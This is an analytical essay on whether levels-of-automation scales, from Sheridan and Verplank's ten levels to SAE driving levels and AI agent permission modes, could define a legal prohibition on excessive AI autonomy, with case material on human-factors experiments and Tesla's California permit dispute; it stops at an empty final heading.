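# Levels of automation as a basis for defining prohibited AI autonomy

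## What a level scheme is and what a prohibition would need from it

A level scheme is a numbered scale that rates how a person and a machine divide a piece of work between them. It runs from the person doing everything to the machine doing everything without anyone having to watch. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an influential early scheme in 1978, with ten levels, for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The best known today is the car industry's, which runs from 0 to 5. Ships, aircraft, weapons and AI software now have scales too, and often several competing ones.

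Engineers drew up these scales to describe and design machines. Lawyers and diplomats turned to them later for a different reason. Some governments, companies and campaign groups want to forbid AI from acting with too much autonomy in certain tasks, such as choosing whom to attack, and anyone drafting such a prohibition has to define how much is too much. Whether a numbered scale could supply that definition depends on details that are easiest to see in a small, harmless case.

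### Four ways to update a computer

A program that keeps a computer's software up to date could work at any of four levels:

1. It suggests. A message tells the person that an update exists, and the person fetches and installs it.
2. It asks first. The program fetches the update and installs it only after the person clicks "yes".
3. It acts unless stopped. The program announces that it will install the update at 3 a.m., and does so unless the person cancels.
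4. It acts alone. The program installs the update and restarts the computer, whatever the person is doing.

Windows has a similar numbered scale for updates. According to Microsoft's *Configure Group Policy settings for automatic updates*, when an administrator picks option 2, Windows notifies the computer's users that updates are ready to download. Under option 3, it downloads them in the background and leaves the user to install them. Under option 4, it installs them on a schedule, by default at 3 a.m., and a signed-in user can delay the restart. A separate setting restarts the computer when a timer of 15 to 180 minutes runs out, even if someone is working on it.

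A function is one piece of a task that a designer can automate separately. Downloading, installing and restarting are three functions. Under option 4, Windows installs without anyone's consent but lets the user delay the restart, so no single level number describes the whole arrangement. Some schemes therefore rate each function on its own. The National Academies' *Levels of Automation* (2020), a survey of scales for unmanned vessels, reproduces a table from the ship certifier Bureau Veritas with separate columns for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. At the degree named "human delegated", the ship's system does everything except decide.

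A threshold is the level at which a rule starts to forbid or require something. A hospital rule that forbids computers to install updates at level 3 or above is in effect a small prohibition on machine autonomy, with its threshold at level 3.

### Approval, veto and the loop

A level 2 program needs a person's approval to install the update, while a level 3 program installs it unless a person vetoes it in time. If the person is asleep, only the level 3 program installs it. A British code of practice for small unmanned vessels, also in the National Academies survey, draws the same distinction between a "directed" vessel, which acts only on command or with permission, and a "delegated" vessel, which declares what it intends to do and gives the operator "a certain time" to object. The table doesn't specify how long, which matters a good deal because a veto is useful only if the operator has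 enough time and information to use it. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* points out that decisions will often move too fast for useful intervention, and that network delays make this worse for a distant operator.

Officials and soldiers usually talk about a decision-making "loop". A human is in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they can veto it, and out of the loop if they have no part in it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which described only two kinds of control system, those with a human in the loop and those without. The phrase has since appeared in prohibitions. A 2024 White House framework bars US agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

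DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Defense Department to drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether. One of his reasons is that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on how one defines the process. Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates to keep a car at a safe distance. The person who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping speed and distance. A drafter can fix this by naming the function. DiNapoli's other objection, that the vocabulary sets no minimum for what the person contributes, is harder to address. The United States, in a 2024 submission to the United Nations Secretary-General, described an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes the system recommends, and who therefore exercises little or no judgment. A scale that records only whether the machine needed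 approval would still count this as full human approval.

### One model at several levels

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can be used for many tasks its maker did not specify in advance, unlike a software updater, which does one job. The language models behind chatbots are familiar examples. An agent is a general-purpose model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it these tools and determines which actions need a person's approval. A deployment is the model together with its scaffold, permissions, users and setting.

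The distinction matters because the level can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several settings for its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent reads files freely but stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, which does not count as approval here because no person gives it. Another mode, meant only for isolated machines, lets nearly everything run. Users can switch modes mid-session with a keystroke. The default can also change. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the standard setup still required approval before every file write and command. The current documentation lists auto mode as the usual starting point on three subscription plans.

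Feng and colleagues build on this observation in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capabilities. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised.

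### Why governments and companies look to levels

Part of the appeal of a level scheme is a shared vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that contains the car industry's levels, lists among its purposes clarifying the driver's role and settling questions of scope in laws and regulations. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the task force that wrote the definitions, recalled in Gardner Business Media's *Defining What Vehicle Automation Really Means* that the work would have run into serious trouble unless engineers, legislators and regulators used the same definitions. Arms negotiators face the same problem. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, counted three rival approaches to defining autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that identify, select and attack targets without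 a person intervening. One approach is based on the weapon's technical attributes, another on levels of the human's role, and the third on task and function.

A treaty, contract or company pledge can also name a numbered level, such as "Level 4", as a visible limit that outsiders can point to when someone exceeds it. Because a scale has several levels, duties can increase gradually from one to the next. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), written for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the scheme of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at each higher level.

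In its 2024 submission, the United States rejected a definition of autonomous weapons based on "levels" of autonomy, partly because new technology might make it obsolete. It argued that the law should focus on how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do. It compared the sophistication of the software to a rocket's fuel, which can be solid or liquid without changing how the law of war applies. This is a good objection to scales that rate the machine's sophistication, but it has much less force against scales that rate what the person does. The US military's own definition covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". This is a scale with one step, since it sets a threshold on the human role for a named function.

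The American emphasis on use has another advantage for AI. It is late to stop people from making or owning general-purpose models, as governments often try to do with weapons they fear. Capable models are already available for download, anyone with the files can copy them, and governments can't recall the copies by treaty. The same files may also serve both a bookkeeper and an artillery staff. A ban on use forbids one way of running a model but not the model itself, so a state can accept the ban without giving up software that its whole economy relies on. However, a use is much harder to see than an object such as a missile silo, which inspectors can count, because an operator can change a permission setting in a second and change it back just as quickly.

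### A line, or duties that grow

Lawmakers can use a level scheme to ban systems above a certain level, or to attach duties to each level (testing, record-keeping, operator training) that become stricter towards the top. Many states want both a ban and duties for autonomous weapons. *Laws for LAWS* (Minor, 2023) describes a two-pronged approach with broad support: prohibit autonomous weapons that do not allow sufficient human control, and place positive obligations on the rest. Project Ploughshares, a disarmament group, asks for categories of risk with matching levels of restriction in its *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. The United States also supports two tiers, but it defines the prohibited tier by what a weapon is built to do, such as target civilians, and not by levels.

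Rating errors matter less when a scale is used to set duties that increase with each level than when it is used to define a ban. If an assessor rates a system one level too low, graded duties would let the operator do somewhat less testing than it should, whereas a ban would let a forbidden system be treated as lawful. A ban also gives every developer a reason to land just below the line, for instance by adding a confirmation prompt that nobody reads. A prohibition therefore needs only one boundary from the scale, but that boundary must be much sharper than those needed for graded duties. Most scales were not designed to provide such a boundary. SAE International states that its document should be descriptive rather than normative and imposes no requirements.

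### A sample clause

In its simplest form, a prohibition built on a level scheme would read:

> No party shall operate an AI system at level N or above for function F.

"Operate" makes this a ban on use. "Function F" might be selecting targets, launching a nuclear weapon or training a new AI model. "Level N" is the threshold. The clause is short and sounds exact, and it leaves four questions open:

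- What does the level rate: a model, a product, a deployment, or one function within it?
- Who assigns the level, and on what evidence?
- Where does the line fall?
- Does crossing the line mean more danger?

"AI system" could mean any of the things on the first line of that list. SAE International attaches the level to whichever driving feature is engaged, so one car can change level several times on one trip. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the deployment in its current permission mode. If the level were attached to the model instead, drafters would have to either ban a model that some people run only with approval or permit one that others have set to act alone. SAE also bases the level on the role the design expects of people, whatever they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using basic cruise control still counts as the driver, and the level does not change.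 This is sensible for classifying products, but under a prohibition that worked the same way, a person could stop paying attention altogether without anyone violating it.

Under the 2016 US policy described in Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, manufacturers determined the automation level of their own vehicles, and the road safety regulator reviewed the result and told them if it disagreed. Feng and colleagues would instead have a third party, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, test each agent and certify the highest level at which it may run. A new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it. Good tests are scarce, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and measures, found that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability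 benchmarks, which measure whether a system can finish a task, not whether anyone had to consent along the way. Even a sound test result can quickly become outdated. The Dutch peace organisation PAX warns that human approval in weapon systems can easily be removed, and between rival states there may be no regulator with enough access to notice.

The obvious place to draw the line is between approval and veto, because beyond that point the system can act unless a human objects. But a two-second veto window falls at the same level as a two-day one, and a reflexive approval at the same level as a careful one. Borrowing a scheme's definitions can also permit more than intended. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "user" who approves an agent's actions may be a human or another AI, so a treaty that banned only the top level, where the user merely observes, would allow an agent whose every approval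 came from another AI.

The remaining question is whether danger rises with the level of autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), which sets out five levels of autonomy that an organisation might allow its agents, gives reasons to think it does: human control becomes less direct, actions become harder to reverse, and failures become harder to contain. Some examples suggest otherwise. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a single click of approval first, and judge the risks similar. The United States points to ship defences that hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a gunner could, and to a system that takes control of an aircraft from its pilot when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, China's framework also grades risk in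 five levels, but by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use.

For a given function and a machine of given ability, removing the person usually removes a chance to catch a mistake. The missile defences are an exception because the person is too slow to catch anything. Across different functions, the level is a poor guide to danger. An updater that restarts computers on its own is far less dangerous than a targeting system that waits for a tired officer to click "yes". The choice of function (F) may therefore matter more to safety than the choice of level (N).

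## The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank and the experiments that tested them

Sheridan and Verplank drew up their ten levels for underwater machines in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and arms that a person operates from a distance. The two engineers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a US Navy contract to review how people control such machines and how much of the control a computer could take over. At the time, divers did much of the underwater work. They were close to the limits of human diving depth and were dying in alarming numbers in the North Sea.

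Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) recount in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody yet had robots that could do the job alone or understood how to build them. Sheridan and Verplank suggested giving the computer part of the job instead. In supervisory control, as engineers call it, a person assigns tasks to a machine and then watches it carry them out.

T. L. Brooks was building a system of this kind at the same laboratory. To program it to take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position, and entered commands to grip, turn the wrist half a circle and pull. Resistance above a set level meant the nut was still on the thread, so the program gave it another turn. The operator could save the sequence and then run it with a single button. The operator could also take immediate control of the arm by pulling on the control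 stick, or halt everything with a stop button. The ten levels describe how much of a step like this the person hands over to the computer.

### The ten levels

Most people know the scale from a shorter version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, it runs as follows:

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
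|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
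| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The computer acts |

Approval turns into veto between levels 5 and 6.

From level 7 upwards, the person can no longer prevent the action, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. At level 7 the person always gets a report. At level 8 they have to ask for one, which they are unlikely to do if they don't know that anything has happened. The scale therefore measures who decides up to level 6, and who is informed from level 7. In practice these can vary independently, since a machine might keep a perfect log or no record at all, whether or not it lets a person veto its actions. A ban with its threshold at level 6 would not use the distinctions above it, but they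 would matter a great deal to an investigator trying to establish who was responsible for an action.

The 1978 original ran to three pages. According to Johnson and colleagues, it had separate columns for what the person and the computer did, with arrows showing which acts depended on others. The acts were asking for options, getting them, selecting one, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it. The shortened list describes only what the computer does.

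Two of the differences matter for a prohibition. First, the title of the original table limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level described one decision rather than a vehicle, a weapon or a mission. Second, the wording of level 6 changed. In the original, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while in the 2000 version the person gets "a restricted time to veto". A two-second countdown clearly fits the later wording, but it fits the original only if two seconds is plenty of time for that decision. Anyone who borrows level 6 for a law has to choose between requiring enough time to stop the computer and requiring only some time. The original is also incomplete because, as Johnson and colleagues note, it gives the person time to stop the computer but doesn't list stopping it among the person's functions.

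### Four functions instead of one

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed applying the scale separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. The same four functions appear in the Bureau Veritas table for ships.

A hypothetical missile-defence battery with two modes shows why the separation matters. In one mode the crew must approve each launch, and in the other they can only veto it. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for decisions, so the scores for the other functions are rough.

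| Function | What the battery does | Approval mode | Veto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Tracks objects by radar, showing raw signals only on request | 8 | 8 |
| Analysing it | Labels each object as a missile or an aircraft and displays the label | 7 | 7 |
| Choosing an action | Selects which objects to shoot down | 5 | 6 |
| Carrying it out | Launches and guides the interceptor, then reports the result | 7 | 7 |

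There are at least three ways to reduce these scores to one number: take the highest, the average, or the score for the decision. In approval mode, these give 8, 6.75 and 5. A ban on systems "at level 6 or above" would therefore forbid the battery under the first two methods and permit it under the third. Switching to veto mode is the change that most critics of autonomous weapons would worry about, but it leaves the highest score at 8 and raises the average by only a quarter of a point.

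A clause could avoid this by naming the function, as in "level 6 or above for choosing targets", but it would still leave the automation of other functions unrestricted. If software running the analysis at level 7 labels an airliner as a missile, the crew see a missile on the screen, have perhaps a few seconds to decide, and may approve the launch in good faith. The fatal error would come from the analysis, but the clause would allow the system because the decision stayed at level 5.

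### How a veto runs out of time

Level 6 also doesn't specify how many decisions one person has to watch. Suppose a system proposes 240 actions an hour and a competent operator needs 15 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them all takes 240 × 15 = 3,600 seconds, or one hour, so the operator can keep up only if the proposals arrive evenly and the operator never looks away.

Suppose the rate doubles to 480 proposals an hour. Reviewing them all properly would take two hours of work every hour. If the operator keeps spending 15 seconds on each review, the operator reviews 240 proposals an hour and the other 240 go ahead unreviewed. The operator could instead spend 7.5 seconds on each, half the time a sound judgment needs. Either way, the system is still at level 6, because the operator has a chance to veto every proposal.

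The largest share of proposals that one operator can fully review is 3,600 divided by the product of the number of proposals per hour and the seconds each review takes, up to a maximum of 100%. Adding a second operator doubles the capacity. However, real events tend to come in bursts, so this hourly average can overstate how many proposals get a full review. If ten proposals arrive at the same moment, each with a 60-second veto window, a single operator can review only four before the other six go ahead, even if no other proposals arrive that hour.

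When operators have more proposals than they can review, a level 5 system delays action because each proposal waits for approval, while a level 6 system carries out unreviewed proposals once the time for a veto runs out. This is a strong reason to prefer approval where a mistake can't be undone, although a growing queue also gives managers a reason to tell operators to click faster. A rule that permitted vetoes would need to set a minimum review time and limit the number of proposals per operator, in addition to specifying a level.

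### What happened when researchers varied the level

The arithmetic assumes an operator who is alert and understands the situation. Researchers have run several experiments to test whether people stay that way as the machine takes over more of the work.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people carry out a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Each level divided four jobs differently between the person and the computer: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The automation failed several times during the trials, and the participants had to recover.

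Automating implementation improved performance most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people whom it had relieved of implementation recovered less well. Letting the computer select the option reduced workload and improved situation awareness (people's grasp of what was going on), but barely improved performance. When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. More human involvement is therefore not always better, which is a problem for any rule that assumes safety falls steadily as automation increases along the scale.

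A single experiment with 30 participants and one task provides only limited evidence. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results in the same way, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the result always rose with automation, –1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship. Jamieson and Skraaning later criticised the meta-analysis in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

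With more automation, performance was better in normal operation (an average score of +0.51 across 16 experiments) but worse after a breakdown, when people had to take over by hand (–0.34 across nine experiments). Situation awareness was also lower (–0.29). Workload tended to be lower too, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Human factors researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

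The pattern was strongest in experiments comparing machines that only gather and analyse information with machines that also help choose the action. In those experiments, normal performance scored +0.68 and performance after a breakdown scored –0.90. The suggested explanation is that people lose familiarity with the situation when a machine chooses actions for them.

The experiments suggest that people become less able to recover from a failure once the machine makes the choice and the person only agrees to it, which already happens at level 5. This is inconvenient for a prohibition, because the obvious legal line, between approval and veto, falls between levels 5 and 6. In the same data, every step up in automation seemed to add some risk after a failure, which does not support the popular idea that middle levels are best.

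However, the –0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured how people performed after a breakdown, and both shared an author with the meta-analysis. The method also considered only whether each effect was statistically significant, not how large it was. Ranking conditions from less to more automation can also hide which function changed. Endsley and Kaber found lower workload when the computer selected the option, but when their conditions were ranked by overall degree of automation, workload rose with automation.

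### Students and nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning's more fundamental complaint is that most participants were students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and their results for normal performance hardly agree. Airline pilots in a full simulator did better with more automation, with a perfect score of +1. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and neither did active-duty military personnel working on a futuristic task. Another group of military personnel, who were working outside their specialty, did worse with more automation, at –0.82.

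Jamieson and Skraaning added to these an experiment of their own, which they were still preparing for publication. Licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control room simulator, with four levels of automation for their procedures. More automation made no difference to their performance or workload, but it had a large positive effect on their situation awareness (a score of +1), the opposite of the general trend.

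One possible reason is that trained operators who know their plant can use the time automation frees to monitor it more closely, whereas students who learned the task that morning may stop paying attention. The data don't show whether this explanation is right, but they do show that a regulator can't apply results from students directly to a control room or an air-defence crew.

But the nuclear results don't contradict the finding that matters most here, that higher levels of automation leave people less able to take over when it fails. Jamieson and Skraaning list no result for how well their operators took over after a failure. Of the five experiments with non-students, only the one with air traffic controllers has such a result, and it found no effect. So there is almost no evidence on whether the finding holds for professionals, and a rule based on human veto would depend on their ability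 to step in.

Research on ordinary drivers is more recent and also inconclusive. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers' situation awareness was worse than in manual driving if they were doing something else at the same time. Adaptive cruise control still requires drivers to watch the road, while a highly automated car lets them turn to other tasks, but the harm depends on whether they do so. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Some found problems with workload, while others found workload similar to that of manual driving.

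### Whether the levels help designers

David Kaber, Endsley's co-author in 1999, reopened the subject in a 2018 position paper, which a journal published alongside several replies. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results and that researchers should study real working environments more. But he argued for keeping the levels, saying that they were convenient, that designers had nothing better, and that finer levels might predict human performance more accurately. He also cited the car industry's adoption of a scale as evidence that levels were useful.

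Jamieson and Skraaning would consider dropping the concept. They trace it to work from 1951 and argue that if it still makes unreliable predictions after 65 years, the concept is probably at fault, not a shortage of data. The lack of a replacement does not make a poor model good. Christopher Wickens, who developed the four-function model with two others, disagreed. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

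Practitioners have given the levels a mixed reception. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had begun with strict definitions of automation levels for their pilots. After some experience, some of them concluded that the definitions "assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which can't be ranked from less to more automated. The airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

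Levels of automation can serve as the basis for a prohibition even if they fail to predict performance. Regulators can ban level 6 without predicting how well each operator would have used a veto, just as they can set a speed limit without predicting how well each motorist drives. But it must be clear which systems are at level 6, and the airlines' experience casts doubt on whether it is, as do several of the objections that Johnson and colleagues raised in 2011.

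The levels may not be in order. A computer that lists options ranks below one that selects an option. But if the computer can filter the list, and the person has no other way to learn the options, it may have more influence over the outcome than its low level suggests. A targeting program that offers three buildings to strike and leaves out the option of waiting has shaped the decision considerably, yet a careful officer who picks one of the three still acts at level 3.

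Another problem, similar to DiNapoli's complaint about the loop, is that the level depends on how one defines the task. In the Urban Challenge, a US government race for driverless vehicles, some of the losing cars could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic. An engineer could call them semi-autonomous, or fully autonomous at following an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that almost any machine is fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. Broad definitions are more troubling for a treaty. An officer who approves the order "destroy the vehicles in this valley" has approved one action if the strike counts as a single step, but none of the forty actions if each of the forty vehicles counts separately. Sheridan and Verplank limited their scale to a single decisive step, which would have forced people to say what counts as a step, but the widely copied version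 left out that limit. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published levels.

Johnson and colleagues separate self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, from self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, much as Feng and colleagues separate capability from autonomy. A computer at level 6 might be fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed, if it can do every part of a job but never starts one unless a person asks. A clause that forbids "too much autonomy" without specifying which kind could prohibit a very capable tool that does nothing unprompted.

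Their alternative is to design around what the person and the machine need from each other. To approve an action sensibly, for example, a person needs to know the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. This is more useful to a drafter than much of the debate over numbers, because it suggests that an approval requirement could make the machine show its reasons, in a form the person can check, before it requests approval.

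### The advice to abandon levels

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, reviewed many department-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It found the studies unhelpful to designers and recommended that the department abandon the concept.

The task force thought the levels drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. The levels also implied that a vehicle could operate at one level for a whole mission, when its functions may be at several levels at once. The report says that treating the levels as a development plan had led to machines with specific automated functions but little overall resilience.

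Instead of levels, the task force proposed looking at each design in three ways. The first is by user, from the operator of a single vehicle to the team leader and the mission commander. The second is by mission phase, since the right division of work may change when the weather turns or a new target appears. The third is by the design's trade-offs. For instance, a system tuned for the best result in familiar situations may become brittle in unfamiliar ones.

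The Department of Defense had asked the Defense Science Board to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively, and the board considered proven features such as automatic landing underused. It criticized levels as a tool for designing machines. That doesn't show that they are a bad tool for prohibiting some machines, because a prohibition only has to separate what is allowed from what is forbidden, while a designer has to choose among thousands of arrangements. But the board's point that several levels can apply at once matters for prohibitions too. During a single strike, a commander may approve the mission, a team leader may be able to veto changes to the plan, and the operator of the vehicle may have no say over when it fires. If a clause requires "human approval" without naming the decision and the person who must make it, the commander's earlier approval of the mission would satisfy it.

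## The SAE driving levels in road law

In 2012, the Defense Science Board advised the US military to drop levels of autonomy. In January 2014, SAE International, which writes standards for vehicle engineers, published a new set of levels for cars. Carmakers and regulators have since had to work out what follows from a car's level, often with a lot of money at stake. The edition in SAE International's catalogue dates from April 2021.

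### Four questions, six levels

The scale covers what SAE calls the dynamic driving task: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what appears on it. Choosing a destination and a time to leave falls outside the task, so even a car at the top level goes where somebody tells it to go. Four questions separate the levels:

- Who steers and controls the speed?
- Who watches the road and responds to it?
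- Who takes over if something fails or the car reaches its limits?
- In what conditions does the feature work?

A driving feature's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the maker designed it.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
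| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 2, the car can hold its lane and speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in without being prompted. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching, but must take over when the system prompts them because it has failed or is about to leave its operational design domain. A Level 4 car can handle these situations even if nobody responds, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled person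 could.

The user's power to intervene also changes between Levels 3 and 4. According to SAE International, a Level 3 system disengages immediately when the user asks, whereas a Level 4 system may delay. The delay can be sensible, since a passenger who has just woken up on a motorway might drive worse than the car. But anyone drafting a rule that relied on a human veto would have to decide whether a delayed veto counts.

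The SAE levels differ mostly in how much attention the driver must pay, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's differ mostly in whether the machine needs a human's consent. No SAE level depends on the car asking permission before it acts. From Level 1 upwards, the feature steers or brakes by itself, and the driver overrides it if necessary. The best-known level scheme therefore lacks the boundary between approval and veto, which looked like the obvious place for a prohibition.

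SAE also counts only automation that drives for a sustained period. It leaves out automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only for a moment, so a car that brakes hard without anyone's consent can still be at Level 0. This exclusion makes sense for cars because the driver's job is the same before and after the braking. In a rule on weapons, the same exclusion would be dangerous because a weapon can do all of its harm in a moment.

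### Why a higher level is not a better car

SAE acknowledges that who does the driving and where the car can drive are separate matters, and says it combined them in one set of numbers for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both the level and the operational design domain.

An SAE level indicates little about a system's capability unless the operating conditions are also specified. Some airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has to be far more capable than these shuttles.

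SAE calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". They name different divisions of work, and Level 4 is not meant to be better or more sophisticated than Level 2. SAE also rules out fractional levels, such as Level 2.5.

This is a problem for the sample clause, which forbids systems "at level N or above". "Level 3 or above" is adequate shorthand for features that watch the road themselves, because all features at those levels do so, but not for features that are advanced or dangerous.

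### The maker chooses the level

SAE describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". It also holds that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, because the level reflects what the maker designed the feature to do and what it expects of the user.

Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level either. A Level 5 feature remains Level 5 even if it meets a road it can't handle. A car that its maker intends to sell at Level 4 is at Level 4 during road tests, even if a test driver supervises every mile.

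Basing a car's level on the manufacturer's design intent is reasonable for engineers, because a level based on performance might change at every difficult junction. For a regulator, it means that the manufacturer chooses the level and also has the most to gain from a low one.

### Tesla and the permit threshold in California

California already uses an SAE level as a legal threshold, much as a prohibition on AI autonomy would. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate vehicles with features at Level 3 or higher on public roads, but not to operate vehicles with only Level 2 features.

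Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving, which can change lanes and obey traffic signals on city streets. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla told the DMV in November 2020 that the test version could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris and several other hazards. In December, Tesla added that the software would remain a Level 2 feature even after its release to all customers.

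At the same time, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was predicting Level 5 by the end of the year. The DMV asked about this on a call in March 2021. According to the DMV's notes, released under a public records request, Tesla's CJ Moore replied that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that the software was at Level 2 (California DMV, 2021). Moore said the software would need to drive roughly one or two million miles for each time a driver had to step in before it could reach higher levels.

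Moore was treating the level as a rating based on a car's performance, which is not how SAE defines it. A performance test would also need a lot of evidence. If drivers have to intervene at random, on average once every million miles, the chance of driving three million miles without an intervention is about 5% (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A fleet would therefore have to drive roughly three million miles without an intervention to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no worse than one per million miles. Tesla's pilot had covered just over 153,000 miles, about a twentieth of that distance, and a major software update would arguably restart the count.

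The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2021) thought Tesla should have needed a permit anyway. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, Smith distinguished a system's functional level, based on what its developer thinks it can do now, from its aspirational level, based on what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Smith agreed that Full Self-Driving was functionally at Level 2. But its name implied a higher aspiration, the label "beta" indicated that it was unfinished, and Tesla had enlisted customers to try it out under close supervision. Smith thought this amounted to testing an automated driving system on public roads.

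Smith's argument relies on California's definition of the technology as having the "capability to drive a vehicle" without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. If that meant the capability to drive safely, the definition would exclude unfinished systems that still need a test driver, and California's rules for testing with a driver would apply to nothing. The definition must therefore include systems that can drive by themselves but can't yet do so safely.

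I find no weakness in that reading of the statute, but SAE's own test helps Tesla more than Smith allows.

The maker's stated design intent determines a system's SAE level, and Tesla had stated in writing that the finished product would be at Level 2. But SAE's approach assumes that the maker has one intention, and Tesla's lawyer and chief executive described different ones.

Smith also noticed that SAE's statement that a supervised test car keeps its intended level appeared only in editions later than the one California's regulations cited. Treaty drafters who borrow a scale have to specify an edition and decide who may adopt the next one.

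Tesla's Full Self-Driving remains a Level 2 system whose driver is responsible at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (August 2026). The level does not depend on how often an owner uses the software.

Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026), it already carries passengers in some US cities. The lack of controls alone doesn't establish its level, because SAE also counts people outside the car. A car that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over is at Level 3, and one that a remote person supervises throughout could be at Level 2.

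### The dispute over Tesla's marketing

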